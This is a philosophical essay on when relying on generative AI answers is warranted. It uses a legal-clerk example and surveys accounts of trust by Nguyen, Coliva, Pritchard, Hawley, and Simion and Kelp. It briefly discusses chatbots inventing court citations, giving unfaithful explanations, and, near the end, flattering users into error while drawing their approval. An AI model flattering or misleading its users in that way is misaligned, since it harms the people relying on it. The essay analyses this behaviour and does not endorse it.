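# Warranted reliance on AI outputs and the absence of doubt

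## What trust, reliance, doubt and warrant mean

Generative AI systems, such as chatbots built on large language models (programs that produce text after training on very large amounts of writing), answer questions on almost any subject in fluent prose. People use the answers in legal research, medicine, programming and private decisions. Philosophers, psychologists and computer scientists all study when people are right to do so, using terms such as appropriate trust, calibrated trust and warranted reliance. The question is difficult partly because "trust" in everyday speech can mean depending on something, feeling at ease about doing so, or having a good basis for doing so, and a person can have one of these without the others.

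A user who feels at ease relying on an AI's answer may have no good basis for doing so. Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, cite lawyers who submitted a court brief with six citations to nonexistent cases, unaware that a language model had made them up. Lawyers whose citations were all real could have been in the same state of mind. The philosopher Paul Faulkner observes in *Testimony and Trust* (2020) that a hearer who trusts an honest, well-informed speaker and one who trusts a liar may be unable to tell their situations apart from the inside. This also applies to chatbots, since it depends on the hearer's position and not on the kind of speaker. If anything, a chatbot user is in a worse position. Carson, Luong and Seifert (2025) explain in *Trust and Trustworthiness in Generative Artificial Intelligence* that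 a language model generates its answer from patterns in its training data and does not retrieve it from a particular text, which leaves the checking to the user. Systems that search the web and attach links make checking easier, but the user still has to open the links.

### The terms

To rely on something is to act, or to form a belief, on the supposition that it will perform as needed. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics and Epistemology of Trust* gives the example of a person who sits down, relying on the chair to hold. Reliance is something she does, and it requires no particular feeling. The philosopher Richard Holton, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Trust*, holds that relying on an event requires only planning on it, which a person can do while doubting that it will happen. She may also rely on something because every other option is worse, or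 to save time.

Trust is an attitude towards the thing relied on that goes beyond relying on it, and accounts differ on what it adds. Katherine Hawley, another philosopher, thinks it adds a commitment. Someone who regularly eats a colleague's leftover lunch relies on the colleague to bring too much food. If the two discuss tomorrow's menu and agree to eat together, he trusts the colleague to bring lunch. Annette Baier thinks trust adds an expectation of goodwill, which is why she thinks it can end in betrayal, while mere reliance can end only in disappointment. Because reliance doesn't require trust, even those who think nobody can trust a machine face the question of when relying on one is warranted.

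To doubt a source is to treat it as an open question whether the source is right. Nguyen's *Trust as an Unquestioning Attitude* describes a walker on a muddy field full of gopher holes who inspects the ground before each step and then puts his weight on it. The walker relies on the ground while doubting it. Nguyen identifies one form of trust with no longer asking such questions, so on his account the walker does not trust the ground. Faulkner also counts an absence of doubt among the marks of the kind of trust a speaker can betray. These links make it easy to move too quickly from "she has no doubts" to "she trusts it", and then to "it deserves her trust".

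Trustworthiness belongs to the thing relied on, and it is limited to particular matters. A neighbour who will water the plants as she promised is trustworthy in that matter even if their owner worries that she won't, but she may be unsuited to looking after his daughter. In *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence*, Jacovi, Marasović and colleagues (2020) apply the same limit to AI. They define a model as trustworthy with respect to a "contract", a stated expectation about what it will do, if it is capable of keeping to that contract. They stress that trust and trustworthiness can each occur without the other.

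Reliance is warranted when it meets the standard for being appropriate, and most of the disagreement is about what that standard should be. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes two senses of "warranted". Trust is justified if it is rational, for instance because it rests on good evidence, and well-grounded if the person trusted is in fact trustworthy. Suppose a woman lends £100 to a cousin who has always repaid her. She is justified in counting on the money, even if the cousin has secretly taken to gambling and will not repay this time. If she instead lent it to a scrupulous stranger about whom she knew nothing, her reliance would be well-grounded but not justified. If she lent it to a relative with a terrible record who then failed to repay, her reliance would be unwarranted in both senses.

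### The clerk

Suppose a legal clerk asks an AI assistant 100 questions about case law, and it answers 90 correctly: 78 of the 80 about settled law and 12 of the 20 about recent rulings. Working alone, the clerk would answer 70 of the 100 correctly.

If she accepted every answer, she would pass on 10 errors, compared with the 30 she would have made alone. But 8 of those 10 errors fall among the 20 questions on recent rulings. The assistant is right 97.5 per cent of the time on settled law and 60 per cent of the time on recent rulings, so the overall figure of 90 per cent describes neither kind of question well. The difference may not show in the prose, because a confident paragraph about last month's judgment can read just like one about a century-old doctrine.

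The word "calibration" has two meanings in this field. Trust calibration means adjusting a user's trust to match what the system can do. Model calibration is the match between a model's stated confidence and its accuracy. When a well-calibrated model gives answers with 90 per cent confidence, about 90 per cent of them are right. Jacovi and colleagues use both meanings in one paper, as do many other researchers.

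The assistant's confidence can be calibrated without the clerk's trust being calibrated, and vice versa. Suppose the assistant displayed 90 per cent confidence beside every answer. Its calibration over the 100 questions would be perfect, because 90 answers are right, but the clerk would learn nothing about where to be careful. Displaying 97.5 per cent for settled law and 60 per cent for recent rulings would also be calibrated, and far more useful, but she might ignore the numbers. If she had learned from experience to rely on the assistant for settled law and to look up recent rulings, her trust would be well calibrated even if the assistant displayed 99 per cent beside every answer.

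Even good calibration of both kinds doesn't tell a user which answers are right. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026) reports an earlier finding that showing users confidence scores calibrated their trust without making their decisions more accurate, because users could not tell right answers from wrong ones at the same level of confidence. Similarly, the clerk may know that only 60 per cent of the answers on her 20 recent rulings are right without knowing which 12 they are.

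### Doubt and warrant in combination

Reliance can be warranted or unwarranted, with or without doubt. All four combinations occur, and the cases below illustrate them with the clerk. She relies on the answer in each case, because otherwise there would be no reliance to assess.

| | Reliance warranted | Reliance unwarranted |
|---|---|---|
| **No doubt** | The question concerns settled law. The clerk has checked many such answers against the law reports, found nearly all of them right, and uses this one without a thought. | The question concerns a ruling from last month. The answer reads well and she copies it into a memo, though looking up the ruling would take two minutes. |
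| **Doubt** | The question concerns settled law, and she has the same record of checks behind her. After reading about invented citations she wonders whether this answer is right, finds nothing amiss in it, and uses it. | The question concerns a ruling from last month. She suspects that the answer is wrong and has time to look up the ruling, but she wants to go home and uses the answer as it stands. |

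Jacovi and colleagues similarly divide both trust and distrust into warranted and unwarranted kinds. Their scheme differs in that they define a person who distrusts a system as not accepting vulnerability to what it does, so she holds back from relying on it. The doubting clerk does rely on the system, and her doubt need not amount to distrust, since a person can neither trust nor distrust a system.

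Doubt can weaken the warrant for relying on a source when there is evidence behind the doubt. If the clerk had noticed that a case cited in the answer came from the wrong court, it would be hard to defend going ahead regardless. The doubt about settled law in the table is a general unease with no such evidence behind it, so it takes nothing away from her record of checks. Doubt alone therefore does not show that warrant is missing, and the absence of doubt does not supply it.

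Whether reliance is warranted is also a separate question from whether a particular answer is right. Two of the 80 answers on settled law are wrong, so the clerk will sometimes make a mistake even when her reliance is warranted. Twelve of the 20 answers on recent rulings are right, so copying them carelessly will do no harm more often than not. Automation researchers often score single answers instead, counting acceptance of a wrong answer as over-reliance and rejection of a right one as under-reliance. They would therefore count the careful clerk's two errors as over-reliance.

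### What satisfaction and usage figures record

Developers and employers who want to know whether people trust an AI system tend to look at satisfaction scores, rates of use and numbers of complaints. For the clerk in the top row of the table, these measures would be the same whether she has checked the assistant's record or is copying out an unverified summary. In both cases she is content, comes back the next day and has nothing to report. A complaint requires somebody to discover an error, and the clerk who copies without checking is the least likely to discover one. Rates of use are a poor guide even to whether people doubt a system. Ibrahim and colleagues note that people rely on a system to save time or reduce their workload, as well as because they trust it.

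Asking users to rate their trust in a system is a reasonable way to find out whether they have doubts, but a researcher must also know something about the system's answers to find out whether relying on them is warranted. In *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models* (2026), participants planned a trip, solved a quiz or summarised an article with a chatbot, then rated statements from 1 to 7, including "I am wary of the system", "I am confident in the system" and "The system is reliable". Even the last of these, which seems to describe the system, measures the participant's opinion of it. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* describes an earlier study in which users, shown one explanation at a time, rated unfaithful explanations (those that misrepresent how the model reached its answer) as just as trustworthy as genuine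 ones.

High ratings can accompany worse conversations. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) examined feedback from users of Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service. Conversations that the researchers flagged for a moderate or severe potential to distort a user's beliefs, value judgements or actions received a thumbs-up more often than the baseline. The researchers could seldom observe what users went on to believe or do, so the result concerns potential rather than demonstrated harm. People who click a feedback button may also not be typical users. Still, the result is hard to reconcile with treating approval as a sign that reliance was warranted.

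Ratings are still useful when the user can see the failure. If a program will not run, for example, an unhappy user is good evidence of a bad answer. They are less informative about answers whose faults the user cannot see, which are the ones where she most needs to know whether to rely. Behavioural measures have the same problem if they record only how much people rely. Ibrahim and colleagues describe two common ones, the switch fraction (how often people drop their own answer for the system's) and the weight of advice (how far they move an estimate towards the system's). A clerk who always switched would have a switch fraction of 100 per cent however often the assistant was right. Researchers also have to check the quality of the answers she accepted, and then decide what would have made accepting them appropriate.

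### The competing standards

The four cases in the table are easy to classify because the main standards of warrant give the same result for each. They give different results for a clerk on her first day who knows nothing of the assistant's record, asks about settled law and accepts the answer because it sounds learned. The assistant is very good at such questions, and she is better off for having asked. But she has no real grounds for accepting the answer, and she would have accepted a bad one just as readily. Terminology does little to settle her case. *A Systematic Review on Fostering Appropriate Trust in Human-AI Interaction* (2023) distinguishes appropriate, warranted, justified and well-placed trust, and reserves "warranted" for trust caused by the system's trustworthiness, so trust can be appropriate without being warranted.

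There are four competing standards for when reliance is warranted. Many AI researchers hold that it is warranted when the user's trust matches the system's capabilities and is caused by them. On a decision-based standard, reliance is warranted when it can be expected to lead the user to better choices than she would otherwise have made. Reliabilists in epistemology hold that it is warranted when the source usually gets such questions right or, on a stricter version they call safety, when it could not easily have been wrong about this one. Internalists require that the user herself have access to good reasons for relying, however dependable the source may be.

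## Trust as ceasing to question, and how it differs from having no doubt

Two people can rely on the same thing to the same extent and still react differently when it fails. The walker who tests each step on Nguyen's muddy field is only disappointed when the ground gives way. Someone crossing firm-looking ground with her mind on other things is shocked, and may say that the ground betrayed her. The ground can't have goodwill or make promises, so she cannot have credited it with either. Nguyen thinks she differs from the first walker because she had stopped asking whether the ground would hold.

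He noticed the same difference in himself after another driver lost control and hit him head-on. He still relied on other drivers as much as before, and would have rated their goodwill the same if asked, but he could no longer drive without suspicion.

### The two levels of the attitude

Nguyen defines trusting X to do P as having "an attitude of not questioning that X will P". This attitude comes in degrees. When X is a source of information, the attitude covers what the source reports within some domain, so a patient can trust her doctor about medicine but not about jazz.

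The attitude has two levels, a structure Nguyen takes from Richard Holton's work on willpower. Holton thinks a resolution consists of two intentions, one to do something and another not to let the first be deflected. Nguyen replaces the intentions with dispositions. A person who trusts something is disposed to accept at once that it will do its job and to turn aside questions about whether to accept it. Suppose the clerk trusts her AI assistant on settled law. The first disposition leads her to write down the time limit it gives her for a contract claim. The second leads her to carry on as before after a colleague grumbles over lunch that chatbots make things up.

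The colleague's grumble is weak evidence, but anyone deliberating about the assistant's answers would give it some weight. The clerk never starts deliberating, so she doesn't weigh it. Nguyen insists that someone who trusts is disposed not to open the question at all, and need not judge evidence badly or lean towards a favourable conclusion. Her trust is resistant, meaning that she needs a stronger reason to reopen the question than one that merely counts against the answer.

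Strong enough reasons do reopen a settled question. Nguyen imagines trusting a friend on film trivia, then finding good reason to think the friend is wrong about the cast of Ozu's *Late Spring*. He questions that claim but still accepts the friend's other claims. Similarly, if the clerk sees that a cited case comes from the wrong court, she can look it up and still trust the assistant. Her trust ends when she loses the disposition not to question, so that any stray consideration is enough to make her check.

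Nguyen is confident that this form of trust exists but much less confident about these details. He does not present it as the only form. People also trust one another by counting on goodwill or a commitment, and they often trust in both ways at once.

### What the attitude is for, and what it costs

A novice climber hanging from a rope relies on it for her life. She has probably read that modern ropes do not break in ordinary use, but she may still keep testing the rope and telling herself that it will hold, which keeps her from giving the wall her full attention. The trainer Arno Ilgner has beginners climb a little above their last anchor point and jump off repeatedly until they are bored. They probably learn little about ropes between the tenth fall and the fiftieth, but by the fiftieth they have stopped thinking about the rope. An experienced climber can put all her effort into the climb.

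Nguyen thinks creatures with limited minds need this attitude. A person working through a long argument has to use her earlier conclusions without rechecking the grounds for them, which means trusting her memory. She also has to accept much of what other people tell her. A doctor relies on journal articles, which depend on the work of statisticians and instrument makers, and no patient could retrace all of that. The clerk faces the same problem on a small scale. If looking up an answer takes two minutes, checking all 100 takes three hours and twenty minutes. Checking only the 20 about recent rulings takes forty minutes and catches 8 of the 10 errors, but she has to be willing to accept the other 80 unchecked.

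Trusting a source saves effort only because the user stops checking it, which also leaves the user vulnerable to changes in it. Nguyen and his spouse keep a shared shopping list in a Google document, and whoever is in the shop buys what is on it. This saves them both a good deal of thought, but it also means Google could change what they buy by adding or deleting an item. Users depend on more than Google itself, because its search engine uses components from thousands of researchers and institutions, and those components can change without users noticing. The developer of a legal assistant can likewise replace the model behind it, and the clerk's record of checks then applies to a system she no longer uses.

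Nguyen also thinks that people can now be gullible about technology as well as about what others tell them. A technologically gullible person builds each new device into her life before considering how it will change what she attends to and wants. For example, the daily scores on a fitness tracker may become her reason for exercising. Similarly, a clerk could look up every citation the assistant gives her but adopt, without noticing, its selection of which issues in a case matter. Nguyen wants people to take up the unquestioning attitude with great care rather than give it up, but he offers no test for how much care is enough.

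### Having no doubts without trusting

Hawley has stressed that failing to trust something is different from distrusting it, and Nguyen's account allows for a state between trust and distrust. Nguyen distrusts icy ground and examines it. He trusts the pavement, and continues to trust it when he comes across one uneven slab. He neither trusts nor distrusts an ordinary hiking path. He may walk for some time without questioning the path, but a bumpy stretch is enough to make him look down. Even before he reaches that stretch, when he has no doubts about the path, he does not trust it.

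A user who has no doubts about an AI system may therefore still not trust it. To find out, a researcher would have to know how the user would respond to a modest reason for doubt, which depends largely on why she has no doubts now.

A person may have no doubt about an answer because the question never occurred to her. A clerk who copies out an answer on her first day, but would have looked it up if anyone had mentioned invented citations, is like the walker on the hiking path. But a person can also trust deeply without ever having asked the question. Nguyen's toddler eats whatever his father hands him and has no reasons for doing so, and Nguyen regards this as a paradigm case of trust.

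When evidence has settled the question, it matters what that evidence was about. If the clerk has looked up last month's ruling and found that the assistant summarised it correctly, she has no doubt about the answer, but she is now relying on the law report. If she has checked a long run of the assistant's answers on settled law, her evidence is about the assistant. That evidence can lead her to stop asking, but it doesn't always. The novice climber may have all the evidence she could want about the rope and still worry.

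Or she may have begun to feel a doubt and put it aside. Nguyen's second disposition serves to deflect doubts, so a deflected doubt is often a sign of trust, though not necessarily of good judgement. A clerk with a long record of checks can reasonably ignore a colleague's grumble, but not a citation to the wrong court. She may also drop a question for one afternoon because she is tired or facing a deadline, without any standing disposition to do so.

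With generative AI, a reader may also have no doubts because nothing in the text prompts them. Readers of human writing can use hesitation, clumsy phrasing and garbled references to decide what to check. But an invented case in an AI's answer can have a plausible name, a real court and a year, and appear in the same even prose as everything around it. Experiments are needed to establish how strongly this fluency affects users. A clerk who would question anything odd then questions nothing, because she sees nothing odd. She need not trust the system in Nguyen's sense, since she is willing to question the answer but has seen no reason to. A notice beside the answer saying that it concerns a recent ruling would probably make her look it up, whereas a clerk who trusts the assistant is more likely to read past the notice.

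### Doubting and trusting at once

On Nguyen's account, a person can trust something while having general doubts about it. He imagines a memory researcher, Esi, who studies how memory fails and accepts that her own may fail too. She still acts without question on what she remembers about breakfast or the time of her doctor's appointment, so she trusts her memory. A clerk could likewise give a talk on AI-invented citations and then go back to copying out the assistant's answers without question.

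Some philosophers go further and argue that a person can trust someone to do something while doubting whether he will do it. Holton's central example is the trust fall, in which a person lets herself fall into the arms of others without knowing whether they will catch her. She decides to trust them in order to find out. Holton concludes that trust can be voluntary and can go beyond the evidence. Carter (2022), in *Therapeutic trust*, describes a related case in which a man going away for the weekend leaves his house and pets with his 16-year-old nephew, though he could leave them with a dependable friend. The nephew has no record of responsibility, but the man hopes that the experience will make him trustworthy. Philosophers call this therapeutic trust.

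Hieronymi (2008), in *The reasons of trust*, argues that such cases fall short of full trust. The uncle may have many reasons for wanting to trust his nephew, such as the good it would do the boy. But in her view, the reasons for which one person trusts another to do something concern whether the other is trustworthy in the matter at hand, not the benefits of trusting. The more the uncle has to rely on those benefits, the less he trusts. Full trust requires him to believe that his nephew will look after the house, and without that belief he has only entrusted the house to him.

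Hieronymi supports this with two cases. In one, a woman tells a friend a secret, fully confident that he will keep it. In the other, she has doubts but tells him anyway, perhaps because she thinks friends should trust one another. He gives the secret away both times, in the same circumstances and for the same reasons. Hieronymi thinks the woman is more vulnerable to betrayal when she is fully confident, because there is more trust to betray. She also argues that people can fairly complain when others trust them without believing in them. If the nephew learned why he got the job, he could say that his uncle doesn't really trust him.

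Carter accepts neither argument. He points out that completely irrational confidence on the woman's part would not have made the betrayal any worse, and that the nephew could just as naturally thank his uncle for trusting him in spite of his doubts. This second objection shows only that ordinary speech doesn't settle the matter, since it permits both the complaint and the thanks. A case in Patrizio's *Trust's Meno problem* (2023) also supports the belief-based view. Xavier knows that Yasmin is reckless and dislikes children, but lets her babysit in the hope that she will change one day. It seems natural to say that Xavier lost his trust in her when he learned what she was like, and that he is now merely hoping.

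Thomas Simpson (2023), in *Trust: A Philosophical Study*, argues that people use the word "trust" for several attitudes, including trust that follows the evidence and trust that goes beyond it. It may therefore be a mistake to look for a single correct account of trust. Simpson thinks it is more useful to ask why each attitude matters, and he holds that trust should normally follow the evidence.

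Nguyen agrees with Hieronymi that the trust fall is not full trust, and for much the same reason: people hold trust falls because they do not yet trust one another and want to learn how. Hieronymi thinks full trust would add a belief that the others will come through, while Nguyen thinks it would add a settled mind. The novice climber can believe that the rope will hold and still be unable to stop asking whether it will. Arnon Keren has raised a question about the belief-based view, which is what anyone gains by really trusting if she could get the same results by acting as if she trusted. Patrizio answers that well-placed trust compliments the other person. For ropes and software, Nguyen's account suggests a simpler answer, which is that someone who only acts as if she trusted them still has them on her mind.

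Little of the case for therapeutic trust applies to the clerk. Carter thinks such trust can succeed only with someone who is open to it. A teenager who has closed herself off after a trauma may babysit well without any trust growing from it. The assistant's answers on recent rulings will not become more accurate because the clerk has accepted them. She can imitate the trust fall by using answers she doubts to learn how good they are. But she will find out whether they were right only if she later looks up the rulings, whereas a person who falls finds out at once whether anyone has caught her.

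Karen Frost-Arnold proposes that to trust someone is to plan on the supposition that he will come through, whether or not one believes it. Carter objects that a parent who lends a teenager the car may trust him and still plan for an accident by buying extra insurance. The insurance limits the damage without making a crash less likely. With information, a precaution usually means seeking further evidence, and someone who does that is no longer taking the speaker's word. By this standard, a clerk may trust her AI assistant even if her firm insures against mistakes, but she does not trust it if she looks up each ruling, however much she likes using it.

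### Whether trust has to come first

A first-day clerk has no evidence for or against the assistant's reliability. Coliva (2025), in *Hinge trust*, argues that, in general, trust comes first and only doubt needs grounds. She draws on *On Certainty*, Ludwig Wittgenstein's notes from 1949 to 1951. Wittgenstein held that people can question some things only by leaving others unquestioned, as a door turns only if its hinges stay put. One "hinge" is that the earth has existed for a very long time. Anyone who did not take that for granted could not treat a geological finding as evidence about the distant past.

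Children acquire language and ways of checking things by believing adults. Until they have these, they cannot assess whether adults are reliable, so their trust cannot rest on such an assessment. As Wittgenstein puts it, "Doubt comes after belief". Later they can use what they have learned to question their teachers and even some of the hinges, as Galileo did with the belief that the earth was at the centre of the universe.

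Coliva takes this to be the nature of all trust, including trust in strangers, textbooks and artefacts. Wittgenstein trusted physics textbooks because he had no grounds for not trusting them, though he had only scattered evidence about how people produce them. Travellers arriving in a new country trust the taxi driver. On Coliva's view, it becomes rational to distrust a source only when it has failed badly or repeatedly under normal conditions, so failing to make something out in a dark room is no reason to distrust one's eyes.

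Coliva agrees with Nguyen that trust is unquestioning, but she uses "reliance" more narrowly. In her view, a driver who takes a faulty car because no other is available neither trusts it nor relies on it, but knowingly runs a risk. This difference is partly verbal. The wider sense of "reliance" is more convenient here because people often use an AI system's answers while doubting them.

If trust is the default, the first-day clerk can accept the assistant's answer without a reason, but a colleague needs a reason to doubt it. Coliva clearly wants the default to cover technology. She mentions that people trust Google Maps with only a rough idea of how it works, and she objects to accounts of trust that exclude AI by definition.

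Coliva's best argument does not extend to the clerk's trust in the assistant, however. It shows that a person must trust something before she can check anything, but the clerk could already read a law report before she met the assistant, and she would keep that ability if she never used it. Coliva defends children against the charge of gullibility on the ground that they have no alternative to trusting, whereas the clerk does have an alternative. Coliva's reply to Crispin Wright does not help the clerk either. Wright thinks that trusting hinges is risky and needs some warrant to make it rational, and Coliva answers that such trust involves only dependence, not risk. Even if that answer works for the age of the earth, the clerk is running a risk, because she might submit an invented case to a court.

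The default is still attractive if people can notice when their trust is misplaced, but that is harder with a technology that has no shared history of use. Travellers who trust an unknown taxi driver know a good deal about taxis, and people know from experience that eyes fail in the dark. When a technology is new, nobody has worked out the conditions in which it fails. The clerk's assistant is much less accurate on recent rulings, but she does not know this on her first day. If she finds a mistake, she cannot tell whether it is due to unusual conditions or the assistant is unreliable in general.

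People learned the limits of search engines, when those were new, by trusting them and sometimes being misled. Lawyers have begun to learn about invented citations in the same way. These examples give a defender of the default a fair reply, but such learning requires somebody to discover the errors, and the lessons can go out of date when developers change their models.

Coliva's exceptions fit the clerk better than her general rule does. A parent hiring a babysitter may have no reason for distrust, but the stakes are high enough that it makes sense to start by neither trusting nor distrusting, and to check references. Coliva recommends the same neutral stance when experts disagree. A clerk who took this stance would look up the assistant's early answers, without assuming they are wrong, until she knows what it is good at. Coliva regards the parent's reasons for caution as practical, not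 epistemic. The clerk seems to have an epistemic reason as well, because she does not yet know under what conditions the assistant fails.

### The basis of trust and its warrant

Nguyen warns against confusing trust itself with the basis on which a person came to trust. He might decide to trust a rope because it has held his weight many times, while his toddler trusts him on no such basis. Neither is questioning what they trust, and that attitude does not reveal how they came to have it. Two clerks may write down the assistant's answers on settled law without questioning them, one because she has checked dozens of them and the other because she liked the tone of the first. Nobody could tell from their lack of doubt, or even from their trust, whose reliance was warranted.

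The account affects what a standard of warrant has to assess, though it does not supply the standard. Someone who relies while doubting can decide case by case, but someone who trusts has largely settled in advance how she will treat answers she has not yet seen, so her basis for trusting has to be good enough for those answers too. The clerk's record of checks on settled law may well be good enough for the next question on settled law, but it does not cover recent rulings. If she thinks of "case law" as a single domain, she can easily come to accept the AI's answers about recent rulings as well, and because trust is resistant to questioning, minor signs of trouble may not stop her.

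A good basis for reliance can also stop being good. Suppose the developer replaces the clerk's assistant with a less accurate model and she sees no sign of the change. If warrant depends on how reliable the source is, she may lose it as soon as the model is replaced, but if it depends on the reasons available to her, she may keep it until she has some indication of the change.

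## Whether an AI system can be trusted or only relied on

On Nguyen's account, people can trust ropes, pavements and software. Most philosophers who write about trust would say that the experienced climber merely relies on her rope, however little she thinks about it. Viehoff (2023), in *Making Trust Safe for AI?*, calls their accounts agent-centred. On these accounts, trust is reliance plus a further attitude that makes sense only towards a being with advanced capacities for agency. If they are right, a clerk who says she trusts her AI assistant is either speaking loosely, as people do when they say they trust a car to start, or crediting it with capacities it lacks.

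### Why trust might need an agent

Baier's best-known example is Immanuel Kant, whose neighbours in Königsberg supposedly arranged part of their day around his punctual walks. If he had stayed at home one day, he would have disappointed them but not betrayed them, because he did not walk for their sake. Treating someone well is not enough for trust either. *In AI We Trust* (Ryan, 2020) retells Nancy Potter's case of a sexist employer who treats the women on his staff well only because he fears legal sanctions. They can rely on him to behave, but if they know his reasons, they do not trust him.

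Karen Jones adds that trusting someone involves expecting them to be "directly and favorably moved" by the thought that you are counting on them. A friend who keeps your secret because he cares about you meets that expectation, but one who keeps it to stay out of trouble is only reliable. Giubilini, writing on the University of Oxford's Practical Ethics blog, illustrates the difference between trust and reliance with Holton's example of a climber who can grab either a rope or a companion's hand. The climber could calculate whether the rope will hold, and perhaps whether her companion is strong enough, but not whether he will be willing to make the effort.

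Hawley holds that to trust someone is to think that he has a commitment and rely on him to meet it, while to distrust him is to think that he has the commitment but not rely on him to meet it. Where there is no commitment, as with Kant's walks, neither trust nor distrust is appropriate. Because her account requires no particular motive, it is easier to extend to machines than Baier's or Jones's, though someone would still have to explain how a machine comes to have commitments.

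Ryan uses these ideas to argue against the European Commission's High-Level Expert Group on AI, which proposed in 2019 that people should be able to trust AI technology itself as well as the organisations behind it. He thinks AI can meet three conditions for trust, since a passenger can have confidence in a self-driving car, the car can be competent, and she is vulnerable to what it does. But he thinks the car cannot betray her and is not a proper target of blame. Nothing matters to it, so her dependence on it cannot give it the right kind of motive. Some theorists treat trust as a prediction from past performance. An AI system could be trusted in that sense, but Ryan replies that they are describing reliance. *Limits of Trust in Medical AI*, a paper on clinical systems, also concludes that people can rely on AI but cannot trust it.

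Ryan was writing about AI built for specific tasks. A chatbot can produce sentences about being glad to help and taking care. If the clerk types that a client's case depends on the answer, this may change the reply, which looks like the responsiveness Jones describes. Ryan's argument still applies, because he distinguishes acting as if moved from being moved. But chatbot users see many of the usual signs of goodwill, so they are more likely than a car's passengers to assume the goodwill is real.

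The argument depends heavily on betrayal being the mark of trust, but Viehoff doubts that the two are so closely connected. When a student he trusted to come to an online office hour does not appear, he is annoyed, but "betrayed" would be far too strong. Yet a violinist whose bow fails during a concert feels more than disappointment. Viehoff suggests that failed trust always involves a sudden reversal of expectations, which can happen with an object as well as a person. This weakens the case against trust in machines. But if trust is only unquestioning reliance, then Kant's neighbours trusted him once they stopped thinking about his walks, and the difference between a caring friend and a frightened employer needs another explanation.

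Pepijn Al, in *(E)-Trust and Its Function*, acknowledges the further objections that some people do experience trust towards AI and that people trust other non-human things, such as animals and institutions. He nevertheless argues in *Is it possible to trust Artificial Intelligence (AI)?* that trust has a function that is absent between humans and AI. As Viehoff explains the idea, trusting people can motivate them to do what we depend on them to do, which helps us cope with depending on them. This is a good reason to want a concept of trust that applies only to agents. It is less clearly a reason to deny that there are other kinds of trust, and Nguyen could answer that no longer having to think about a rope is useful too.

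### Whether an informant must believe what it tells people

In *Generative AI is untrustworthy*, Pritchard (2026) proposes that a trustworthy informant must present information she believes to be true. A liar fails this condition even if he tells the truth by mistake. By looking for just one necessary condition, Pritchard avoids having to say what trust in general adds to reliance.

In a harder case, which Pritchard takes from Jennifer Lackey, a creationist schoolteacher teaches evolution accurately because her job requires it and hides that she doesn't believe it. Pritchard says the pupils can and should rely on what she tells them. But suppose one of them gave up his religious family's creationism because of her lessons and later found out what she believed. Pritchard expects that he would feel betrayed, and concludes that the teacher was not trustworthy.

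Pritchard argues that generative AI does not understand its own sentences, so unlike the teacher, who could have believed what she taught, it can neither believe nor disbelieve them. This makes it more like a thermometer than a liar, and it cannot be worthy of the trust people place in one another. In his view, people who trust it in that way have succumbed to the ELIZA effect, the tendency, named after an early chatbot, to attribute human thought to a program because its output seems human.

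The argument has three premises: a trustworthy informant presents what it believes, belief requires understanding, and generative AI does not understand what it produces. Critics are most likely to dispute the third. Pritchard defends it mainly by arguing that these systems learned from vast amounts of human material to mimic human thought, and that mimicking thought is different from thinking. He mentions in a note that some researchers disagree. They could accept his description of the training and still question whether the system learned only to mimic. Perhaps a program could not imitate good legal reasoning on thousands of unfamiliar questions without some grasp of the law.

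Pritchard also cites errors that no person would make. A change of a few pixels, invisible to people, may cause a system to badly misdescribe an image it had described correctly. This is good evidence that it does not see as people do. But it could still understand some things, even if its understanding fails under different conditions from human understanding. The works Pritchard cites against AI understanding date from 2019 to 2025, and later systems may differ from the ones they discuss. Better performance would not settle whether a system understands, because someone who regards its output as mimicry could regard the improvement as more accurate mimicry.

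The first premise is also less secure than it looks. The pupil may feel betrayed because the teacher let the class think she was sincere, and a developer that says plainly that its assistant has no beliefs has not deceived anyone in that way. Similarly, viewers who learn that a newsreader has no opinion about the story she is reading will probably not feel betrayed, since they took her to be speaking for the newsroom. Pritchard could reply that somebody in the newsroom believes the story, whereas usually nobody at the developer has read the assistant's answer to the clerk's question, let alone believes it.

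Even if the argument succeeds, it does not show that the clerk should stop relying on the assistant. Pritchard thinks the pupils should rely on their teacher even though she does not believe what she tells them. He does hold that relying on generative AI alone is inappropriate, but for the separate reason that it could too easily be wrong.

### Obligations without a mind

Simion and Kelp (2023), in *Trustworthy artificial intelligence*, think that most accounts of trustworthiness are modelled too closely on human psychology. People can sensibly ask whether a self-driving car is trustworthy, and learning that the car has no goodwill would not settle the question.

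Simion and Kelp consider whether Hawley's account would do better if an AI system took its commitments from its design. Suppose a system for diagnosing cancer has a design flaw that leaves it unable to recognise the simplest tumours. On this account, it keeps its commitments by working as designed, so it is as trustworthy as a system that does recognise them. Hawley answers the human version of this problem by saying that people who take on a role also take on the commitments that go with it. Simion and Kelp reply that particular diagnostic systems have design plans, but the general kind "cancer diagnostic AI" has no design plan that could supply further commitments. They also object that Hawley allows a person to be trustworthy by avoiding commitments. A self-driving car that would not commit to taking anyone anywhere would be useless, and they see no reason to call it trustworthy.

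Their own proposal is that something is trustworthy with regard to a task if it has a strong enough disposition to fulfil its obligations to perform that task. The context determines which tasks matter and how strong the disposition has to be. An AI system gets its obligations from its functions. A heart has the function of pumping blood because earlier hearts pumped blood, which benefited their owners and helps explain why hearts still exist. A heart that fails to beat at a normal rate is not doing what it is supposed to do, though it has no intentions and has promised nothing. Choi explains in *The Trustworthiness of AI* that on this account a system is obliged to perform a task if the task is its function, either because of a history like the heart's or by design.

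Trustworthiness is more than reliability, because a system can be reliable at things it is not supposed to do. The clerk's assistant might reliably write answers of about 300 words, but that would not make it trustworthy. If its function is to answer questions about case law correctly, it has a strong disposition to perform that function on settled law and a weak one on recent rulings. Whether someone can truly call it "a trustworthy legal assistant" depends on whether recent rulings matter in the conversation. They probably do in a law firm but may not in a course on legal history.

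General-purpose chatbots are more difficult for the account because it is unclear what their function is. In *Simion and Kelp on trustworthy AI*, Carter (2023) accepts that the account works neatly for cancer diagnosis, where the system's function is to represent something correctly, but doubts that it extends straightforwardly to systems with other kinds of function. If a chatbot stays in use because people like its answers, then pleasing them might be its function in the sense that pumping blood is the heart's. Sharma and colleagues found that users may approve of conversations that could mislead them, so on this reading a chatbot that flatters its users into error could be fulfilling its function. Simion and Kelp could appeal instead to the purpose the developer designed it for, but they would have to separate that purpose from the details of the design, which may be as flawed as those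 of the diagnostic system.

### Trust in the people behind the system

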